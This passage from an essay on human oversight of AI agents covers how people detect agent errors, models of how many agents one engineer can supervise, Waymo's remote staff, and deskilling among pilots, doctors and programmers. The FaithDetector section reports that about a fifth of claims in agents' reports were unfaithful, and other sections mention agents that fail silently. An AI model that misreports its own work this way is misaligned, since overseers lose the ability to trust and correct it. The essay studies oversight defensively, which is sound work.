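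*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people found mistakes made by Magentic-UI, an agent that can operate a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. Those in the first study saw the usual display of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

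The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a specification of what the task required. The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right.

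With only 12 participants, the third study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. But the increase in participants' confidence is a reason not to judge an interface by how much people like it or how fast they work with it. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A message to the engineer should therefore give little space to a persuasive account of the agent's steps and instead list what the migration had to achieve and whether each requirement has been met, for example "every order since 11:20 p.m. is available for invoicing: no".

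### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Research from nuclear plants raises a further doubt about whether better displays will be enough. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed crews in a full-plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing, including controllers and interlocks (devices that block an action under certain conditions).

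In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed its activity. The researchers did not find the same benefits. They concluded that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency will help people work with automation that acts as an agent.

The experiments do not establish why the results differed. One possible reason is that a controller has a single job, so a small display can show most of what an operator needs to know, whereas a procedure has many steps, and the effect of each depends on the rest of the plant. The displays also differed between the experiments, so a better design might have helped in the third. An AI agent that migrates a database is much more like the procedure automation than a controller, so a live view of its work may not improve takeovers.

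Experiments outside nuclear plants have been inconclusive. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a US military framework, based on the levels of situation awareness, for displaying what automated agents are doing. More transparency sometimes improved performance, but it had mostly weak effects on workload and little or no effect on awareness. Researchers had interpreted the framework differently, so some of the weak results may come from particular designs.

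Hiding automation from operators can be worse. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which involved MCAS, an automatic flight-control function that its developers designed to work without drawing the pilots' attention. Operators may not need to see every action of a system that cannot do serious harm, but MCAS could do serious harm, and so can an agent with access to a company's live databases.

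### Relying less on the agent's own account

A company can have ordinary software write the parts of the message that require no judgement. Software can count the records in each database, list which programs are connected to which, and look up when the invoices go out. These facts can still be wrong or out of date, but they don't depend on the agent's description of its own work.

Software can also list irreversible actions. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 of 355,942 actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, so most messages could include them all. Simple patterns would miss an ordinary-looking command that sends an email or a payment, so the company would have to add such commands to the list.

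The agent would still explain why it stopped and what it has not checked. It could also state the goal as it currently understands it, next to the engineer's original instruction copied from the record. If the agent's version leaves out that the shop must stay open, the engineer can see the difference at once.

A second model can check the agent's claims before the message goes out. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the record. Their published error rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in their test were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 87% of these, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. About 3% of the claims it did not flag were unfaithful, compared with 10% when the researchers simply asked the same underlying model to look for unfaithful claims.

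However, FaithDetector checks only what the agent has written, so it cannot flag a message for leaving out the invoicing program. Other checkers may be much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a different model to judge whether claims were supported, then compared its judgements with a person's on 99 claims. The person found 63 of them unsupported, but the model marked 37 of those as supported, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A company should test its own checker against a person's judgements before relying on it.

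The engineer can also check for herself the one claim her next action depends on. Before copying orders to the old database, she can look up a recent order in both databases, which should take only a few minutes. She doesn't need to check anything before holding the invoices, because if the message is wrong, customers will only get them a few hours late.

The company could test its messages in drills, using records of past migrations. Some messages would contain a false claim or leave out a deadline. Before acting, each engineer would restate the problem and her plan, as a doctor does in I-PASS, and say how confident she was. The company could then compare kinds of message by how quickly engineers chose an action, how often the action was right, and how confident they were when it was wrong.

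## One overseer for many agents

A clear message helps the engineer only if she has time to read it. Suppose the migration goes well and the company gives her nineteen more agents, each doing a different job. When one agent escalates a problem, she may already be handling another's, and the new message has to wait while its deadline approaches.

### The fan-out estimate

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again, including the time spent finding out what is wrong. Then

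number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots a person can help while one works unattended, and adding 1 counts that robot too. If each of the engineer's agents can work for two hours before needing five minutes of her time, she could handle 120 / 5 + 1 = 25 agents.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each agent needs her just as she finishes with the last one. Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. An agent that makes a silent mistake after ten minutes and asks its first question after two hours has a neglect time of only ten minutes. The engineer could properly look after only three of twenty such agents. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both gave estimates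 that were too high.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for waiting:

number of robots = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another drone, or because the operator has lost track of it and does not realise it needs help. If the engineer's agents wait an average of ten minutes for each five-minute interaction, the estimate falls from 25 to 9.

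In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one person supervised four drones on a mission against air defences, changing the plan when something unexpected happened and ordering the drones to arm and fire. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%, and most of that waiting occurred because the operator had lost track of the situation. With a more automated system that involved the operator only in exceptional cases, the reduction was still 36%. The same reductions would leave the engineer with 8 or 16 agents instead of 25. But the simulation always had four drones, so it did not test whether people could control the predicted number.

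An agent that asks for help at the right moment reduces this delay, because the engineer does not have to notice the problem herself. The delay remains when an agent fails silently. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a report from the same MIT laboratory, describes waiting caused by lost awareness as difficult to eliminate and predicts that it will set a clear limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

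### What people managed with several robots

In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, each person controlled 1 to 12 drones or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. The numbers varied widely, partly because some machines could do much more on their own than others.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood held races in which eight people each had 18 simulated robots to help them find ten targets in a maze, with cash prizes for the fastest. The researchers counted how many robots were making progress at any moment.

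| What the robot did at an obstacle | Robots in action, harder maze | Robots in action, easier maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounced off and kept trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Planned a way round, if it could see one | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Even with the best type of robot in the easier maze, about half of the 18 robots stood idle on average. Some had nothing useful left to do towards the end of a race, so the figures slightly understate how many robots people could manage.

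Olsen and Wood also made the bouncing robots five times faster. People then kept only 1.6 of them going, down from 4.4, because the robots reached their next obstacle sooner. A faster AI model could likewise reduce the number of agents the engineer can keep working, if its only effect is that they reach their next question sooner.

Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot to help, recalling its goal and situation, working out what it should do, and giving the command. They expected choosing and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grows. Their robots all had the same simple job, so there was little to recall. The engineer may have to switch from a database migration to a tax calculation and back, and must recall the goal and situation each time.

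Trained people can also reach their limit when every task is short. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) describes a NASA simulation in which 12 licensed pilots each looked after 4 or 12 air taxis and made the aircraft's radio calls to air traffic control. A call took about 14 seconds. With 12 aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. Errors such as using the wrong call sign were common with both 4 and 12 aircraft.

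A NASA working group has suggested that workload depends on how many exceptions need a person, not on the number of aircraft itself. By that reasoning, 40 agents that each escalate every four hours are no harder to supervise than 20 that each escalate every two. This is probably too optimistic for the engineer, who would have to keep track of 40 projects.

### A queue of escalations

Escalations do not arrive one at a time, neatly spaced. Saephan and Sadler modelled the pilot as the only server in a queue, like a shop with one cashier, and the same formulas work for the engineer. Let λ be the number of escalations that arrive per hour and μ the number she can handle per hour. Then

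share of time she is busy = λ / μ

mean wait before she starts on a case = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

If 20 agents each escalate once every two hours on average, λ is 10. If a case takes her five minutes on average, μ is 12. She is busy 10/12 of the time, or 83%, and the mean wait is 10 / (12 × 2) hours, or 25 minutes.

| Agents | Share of time she is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 4 min |
| 16 | 67% | 10 min |
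| 20 | 83% | 25 min |
| 22 | 92% | 55 min |
| 24 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With 20 agents, the engineer has ten free minutes in an average hour, but the mean wait is still 25 minutes because she cannot use earlier free time to help when three agents call together. The closer she is to being fully busy, the longer she takes to clear the backlog from each cluster of calls, which is why two more agents add half an hour to the mean wait.

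Saephan and Sadler cite research in which operators of several drones performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. If these limits applied to the engineer, she should oversee 10 to 16 agents.

The wait adds to her takeover time. In the earlier duplicate-refund example, she had two minutes to stop the payments and needed nearly all of that time. With 20 agents, about 78% of escalations would still be in the queue after two minutes. She would almost always be too late, however quickly she worked once she saw the message.

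### How much the wait depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that escalations arrive at random and independently of one another, that the overseer takes them in order, and that the queue can grow to any length. It also assumes that there are many short cases and a few long ones. If every case took exactly five minutes, the mean wait with 20 agents would be half as long, about 12 minutes.

The queue can grow without limit only if the agents also keep escalating at the same rate while they wait, as they might if they went on with other parts of their work. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, it cannot raise anything new, and the mean wait is only about 10 minutes for 20 agents and 12 for 22. The wait still becomes very long if the company keeps adding agents, and would be about 75 minutes with 40.

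Other departures from the model make things worse. If she needs one extra minute per case to remember what the agent was doing, she can handle only 10 cases an hour. In the original model, 20 agents produce that many, so she never catches up.

A real takeover sets her back even further. In the earlier example, she took 100 minutes to read the migration record, decide what to do and repair the invoices. About 17 more escalations would arrive in that time. She can clear only two more cases an hour than come in, so she would need over eight hours to work off the backlog. A company that expects its overseer to take over work therefore has to leave her far more free time than one that expects her only to answer questions.

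### When one fault stops every agent

Agents in the same company often depend on the same services, so one failure can make many of them escalate at once. If the company's login system fails, all 20 agents may call the engineer within a minute. An engineer who spends five minutes on each call would reach the last agent after 95 minutes, and the average wait would be about 48 minutes. If each problem had to be solved within half an hour, the engineer would solve six in time and miss the other fourteen.

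She could save most of that time by noticing that the 20 problems have one cause. This may be hard to see, because one agent may report a failed test, another a missing file and a third a lack of permission. Software can help by grouping requests. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, describes a feature of his company's product, Kin, that collects requests when an application sends more than ten in a minute and lets the user settle the extra ones with one answer. That would help when a login system fails, but it would also let her approve a dangerous command along with thirty harmless ones, so the software should group only requests for the same action on the same system.

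### Waymo's remote staff

Robotaxis are a working example of a few people supporting many machines. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis and employs remote staff who advise a car, without steering it, when it is unsure what to do. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told US senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but they had done so only in training. The car can also reject a suggestion, according to Interaksyon's version of the story.

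Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). That is one worker for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will have been parked or charging.

The ratio doesn't measure how busy the staff are, which also depends on how often cars send requests and how long each answer takes. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week. If every ride produced one request, each staff member would receive about 34 an hour and have less than two minutes to answer each one. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how often people intervene and how long the connection delays are, among other things. The resulting report describes widely varying safety practices and criticises the companies for disclosing so little.

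A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 had much the same effect as the failed login system. Traffic lights went dark in large parts of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in a spike. A backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. The company suspended the service that evening.

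With the staffing that Waymo disclosed two months later, 70 people would receive 300 requests if one car in ten sent one at the same moment. If each answer took a minute, the last cars would wait about four minutes. That wait is short for a coding agent but long for a car at a junction. The cars were able to stop, but stopping did not make the traffic around them safe.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, even when the whole city goes dark. Hiring enough staff for such a day would leave most of them idle the rest of the time.

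A company should not use Waymo's ratio of one person to 43 cars as a target for overseeing its agents. A remote worker can often judge a junction from a camera image, while an engineer may have to read for an hour to judge a migration. Waymo's staff also answer the same kinds of question all day and do not have to finish the drive themselves.

### How long Anthropic's agents wait

People who work with AI agents seem able to manage a few sessions at a time. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four in parallel and checks in when he needs to, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on the website for Anthropic's Claude.

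Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Among research staff, the ratio was 19 to 1. These ratios don't show how many agents each person was talking to at once, because the researchers added up the time of all subagents and assumed a 40-hour week for people, as explained in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. An agent that works through the night also raises the ratio without needing anyone's attention.

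Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that a measure based on elapsed time counts a person who has gone home for the night as a bottleneck. Some of the waiting was also harmless, since an agent that has finished a draft can wait until Monday. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

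The time needed to read agents' output is a more worrying limit than waiting. The researchers estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of this text is intermediate work that nobody needs to read in full, but Anthropic's engineers evidently cannot supervise their agents by reading along. They depend instead on summaries and alarms, both of which have weaknesses.

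Employees responded by building tools to manage their agents. According to Fortin, the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. This work included writing instructions for agents, reviewing their plans and monitoring them. The percentages are rough because an automatic classifier produced them from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. The study also covers only one company, which makes the agents it uses, and Anthropic has not released the data.

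Fewer interruptions would let each person run more agents. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with Anthropic's automated check than with the earlier permission prompts. If the engineer's agents had needed five minutes of her time every ten minutes, and now needed it only every ninety, the fan-out formula would raise her limit from 3 agents to 19. But the formula depends on how long an agent can work *acceptably* without her, whereas the check lengthens the time until an agent asks for her. If she takes on 16 more agents because each interrupts her less often, she will have much less time to find the mistakes they don't report.

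### Deciding which agent to help first

The engineer can take urgent escalations first instead of working in order of arrival. Suppose one in ten is urgent, and she always turns to an urgent one as soon as she finishes her current case. In the model with 20 agents, the average wait for urgent escalations would fall from 25 minutes to 4.5, while the average for the others would rise only to 27. Even 4.5 minutes is too long for the duplicate refunds, so software would have to hold those automatically.

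Handling urgent cases first works only if the overseer can tell which ones are urgent. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as anxiously as they would with a bleeding finger. If every agent marks its request as urgent, the mean wait goes back to 25 minutes. Ordinary software could instead order requests by the time left before each agent's next irreversible action, as long as somebody has recorded that deadline.

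A second overseer would help even more. If two people shared the 20 agents and either could take the next case, the mean wait would fall from 25 minutes to about one. If they shared 40 agents, each would be as busy as the engineer was with 20, but the mean wait would be about 11 minutes, because one could often take a case while the other was busy. This assumes that both can handle any case in five minutes, but in practice each would know less about 40 agents than about 20 of her own. If extra reading added a minute per case, they would never catch up either.

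The company can also limit the number of agents. Fortin advises people not to start new work when finished changes pile up faster than they can read them, and the same rule would work for unanswered escalations. To set the limit, the company would need a few weeks of records showing when escalations arrive and how long each one takes, including the rare takeovers that occupy the engineer for hours.

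## Keeping the skill to take over

If the company limits the number of agents, the engineer will have time to take over, but she also has to be able to do the work. If she moved databases by hand for ten years but has only watched agents do it for the last two, she may have forgotten how, which researchers call deskilling. A colleague who joined last year never learned the skill, because agents were already doing the migrations when he arrived. Another colleague can still type every command from memory, but her judgement has weakened, and she no longer thinks to ask which other programs read the old database.

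Each of them needs a different remedy. A few hours of practice may refresh the engineer's memory, but her new colleague needs teaching from the beginning. More typing would not help the colleague whose judgement has weakened.

A takeover depends most on judgement. The engineer can look up the commands for copying the missing orders, or have another tool write them, but she has to recognise for herself that the invoices due out at six are wrong. Routine skill matters more when time is short. If she has only two minutes to cancel the duplicate refunds, she can't stop to read the instructions.

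### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers tested how well the pilots flew by hand and how well they did the thinking that goes with it, such as tracking their position and deciding what to do next.

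| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during the arrival | 1 of 96 |
| Staying within 300 feet of an assigned altitude during the arrival | 10 of 96 |
| Staying within 10 knots of an assigned speed during the arrival | 18 of 96 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to give up a landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after giving up a landing | 6 of 16 |

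The first three rows cover tests of hand flying, and the others cover tests of navigation. Only one pilot completed the navigation test without a significant error. All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in both skills early in their careers, but only two now practised at least sometimes with all the automatic aids off, and none practised the older method of navigating by radio beacons. Their hand flying had held up fairly well, although Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade without use.

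The contrast between hand flying and navigation is less clear than it looks. Pilots missed 19% of the assigned speeds when flying by hand, and 19% of pilots descended below the lowest permitted altitude in the navigation test. Descending too low is usually far more dangerous than missing a speed, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The researchers also had no record of how the pilots performed before they used automation, so some may always have been weak at navigation.

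In another test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed something was wrong but often did too little about it. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked on it, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. The researchers also made every airspeed reading wrong, a failure similar to the one that preceded the crash of Air France 447. Fifteen pilots diagnosed it, but fifteen also set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

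About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the computer handled navigation, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

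Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their judgement only if they follow what the computer is doing. Another possible explanation is that some pilots concentrate less, with or without automation. If Casner and colleagues are right, the engineer could practise while she supervises by working out what the agent should do next before it does it. This would require almost nothing extra, but the researchers doubt that people can stay focused on automation that seldom fails.

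### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it in only some examinations. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

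The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when the software was off. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, the study is observational, and a lot else changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, or from about 42 to 73 per doctor. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

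The patients may also have differed, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They note that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the researchers could not fully compare the two groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

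Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the software on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so the rate should have been around 36%. A heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would have lowered detection both with and without the software. The data also fit the researchers' explanation that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse without it.

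It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it less likely that AI eroded their skill so quickly. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors were paying less attention, and practice might not fix that.

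A newer trial in Norway found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

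| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seemed to keep part of their improvement, but this gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The software therefore helped them without measurably improving or weakening their own skills. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage.

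The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The trial also didn't count growths smaller than 5 millimetres. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, reports that many of the extra growths found with the software are very small adenomas. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Perhaps doctors in both countries became worse only at finding the smallest growths, but neither study can show this.

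A company should therefore take the possibility of deskilling seriously, but it should not use the Polish figure to predict how much skill its engineers will lose. The endoscopists also kept doing at least half of the job, including steering the camera and removing growths. An engineer whose agent does the whole migration gets much less practice than they did.

### Programmers who never learn the skill

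The evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of experience, but none had used Trio. Half of the 52 had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

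Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill that matters most in a takeover. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned this skill by making more mistakes and having to fix them. An engineer who only sees an agent's finished work doesn't get that practice.

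Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers might have scored well anyway.

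Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested whether the loss happens during the work or afterwards. They had 55 computer science students solve programming problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but remembered less of what they had done. They scored 41% on a recall test straight afterwards and 39% two days later, compared with 53% and 52% for the web search group. The ChatGPT group had therefore learned less during the work, and did not forget noticeably faster afterwards.

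Some of what they failed to remember may not have mattered, because the test included details of their own solutions. But an employer can easily miss a failure to learn when the work is good. In Wu, Belem and colleagues' *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could ask for AI help. Those who had used the help did worse alone afterwards than their assisted results predicted. Likewise, a company can't judge whether a junior engineer could take over from an agent by looking at the work he produces with it.

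Wu and colleagues also charged different prices for help. In each puzzle, people had to put six objects in the right order. Between the start and the end, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without access to help, 1.66 for those charged a high price and 1.32 for those charged a low price. These differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people improved more if they spent more of their time working alone before asking for help. Once the researchers accounted for that, how often people asked made no measurable difference.

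### From short experiments to years of work

A quiz taken minutes after a 35-minute task may be a poor predictor of programmers' skills over a career. The programmers might have caught up within a week of using Trio, and Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment does not settle this question.

Studies of whole courses are less alarming. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies in which 1,069 students learned programming with or without AI. Three lasted more than ten weeks. When students could not use AI in the final test, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had learned without it, a negligible difference. The confidence interval runs from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher, so moderate harm or a small benefit is still possible. When students could use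 AI in the test, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than students without it.

AI therefore does not always prevent people from learning to program. But students in a course have teachers, exercises and an exam to push them to learn, and the engineer's new colleague may have none of these. The colleague's employer wants finished migrations, which he can deliver without understanding how they work.

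Longer records of people who practise on their own are more worrying. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those linked to two elite contests. This does not prove that AI slowed anyone down, because the researchers inferred AI use from patterns in the practice records and users chose how to practise. For example, people who were already losing interest may have used more AI.

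Using AI can also build people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, found effects on people's ability to work without AI that ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results seemed to depend on whether the person or the AI did the thinking. None of the studies randomly assigned who did the thinking, so this explanation is likely but not established, according to the review.

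As a precaution that takes little effort, the new colleague could therefore write his own plan for a migration, compare it with the agent's, and ask the agent to explain each difference. He would also have to do some migrations without the agent, because otherwise neither he nor his employer could tell whether he had learned anything from the explanations.

None of these studies followed engineers who supervised agents for years. Such engineers might learn more than the students did, because they see many more problems. Or they might learn less, because an agent that does a whole job leaves them fewer questions to ask than a chat assistant does. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents for this reason.

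### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. The pilots' navigation test used beacons, an old method that flight computers have largely replaced, and a company would waste money making engineers memorise commands that any tool can supply. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

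The pilots went wrong because they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, which pilots have to do with any equipment. Their errors had little to do with old equipment, since all but one could still tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it.

For each skill, the company could ask whether the engineer would need it if the agent stopped or was wrong. She can forget the exact command for copying records, but she still has to be able to find out which programs use a database, tell whether a copy is complete, and reverse a change without losing new orders. When an agent does more work than any person could, as with the bank's hundred thousand payments an hour, staff should instead practise stopping the agent and running the slower service that replaces it.

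### What regular practice would cost

Aviation rules treat thinking skills as fading faster than physical ones. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by visual rules without passengers, but the limit is six months for flying by instruments, which takes more mental work. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their physical skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly.

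Airlines also bring their pilots back to a simulator, commonly once or twice a year. A pilot who spent two eight-hour days there twice a year would train for 32 hours, about 5% of the average 623 hours that the pilots in Casner's study had flown in the previous year.

The table applies this and other arrangements to a team of ten engineers who each work 1,800 hours a year. The hours are assumptions for illustration.

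| Arrangement | Hours per engineer per year | Share of working time | Hours for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days of drills, twice a year | 32 | 1.8% | 320 |
| One job a month by hand, taking five hours instead of one | 48 | 2.7% | 480 |
| The same share as the pilots, 5% | 92 | 5.1% | 920 |
| Half an hour by hand in every eight-hour shift | 112 | 6.3% | 1,125 |

If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, the team would pay between $32,000 and about $112,000 a year. The last arrangement follows Bainbridge's suggestion of some hands-on control in every shift. The estimate for the monthly job is based on the assumption that AI saves 80% of the time, as Anthropic has found for some tasks. The job produces useful work, so the company pays only for the four extra hours.

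Practice also takes an engineer away from her agents. In the earlier example, one engineer supervised 20 agents, and each escalation waited an average of 25 minutes. If practice reduced the number of cases she could handle by 6%, the average wait would rise to about 43 minutes. She would have to give up two agents to bring it back below 25 minutes. When a company already keeps its overseers very busy, even a small amount of practice therefore makes escalations wait much longer, unless each overseer supervises fewer agents.

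If the team has six serious takeovers a year, the least demanding arrangement requires 53 hours of practice per takeover, and the most demanding about 188. If it has only one, the whole year's practice is for that one takeover. These figures illustrate Bainbridge's point that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training. That much practice is worthwhile if a failed takeover could destroy the company's records, but probably not if the worst outcome is a late report.

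The company can reduce training time by training only the people it expects to take over. If three of the ten engineers shared the night calls, the twice-yearly drills would take 96 hours instead of 320. The company could also focus training by planting known errors in an agent's work and retraining the people who miss them, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They also recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

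Engineers can maintain their skills with something cheaper than a flight simulator. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Casner and colleagues likewise cite evidence that desktop computer simulators may be enough to maintain pilots' thinking skills. The engineer could practise most of a migration on a copy of the shop's database with invented customers.

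Some engineers will be tempted to use AI during practice. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the unsupervised online workers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. Other people may want more practice than they get. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control.

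### Whether drills help in a rare emergency

Drills can help people remember how to carry out a procedure. A 2011 medical study cited by Casner and colleagues found that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after one session on a realistic simulator. An engineer who has rehearsed holding back the invoices can probably still do it months later.

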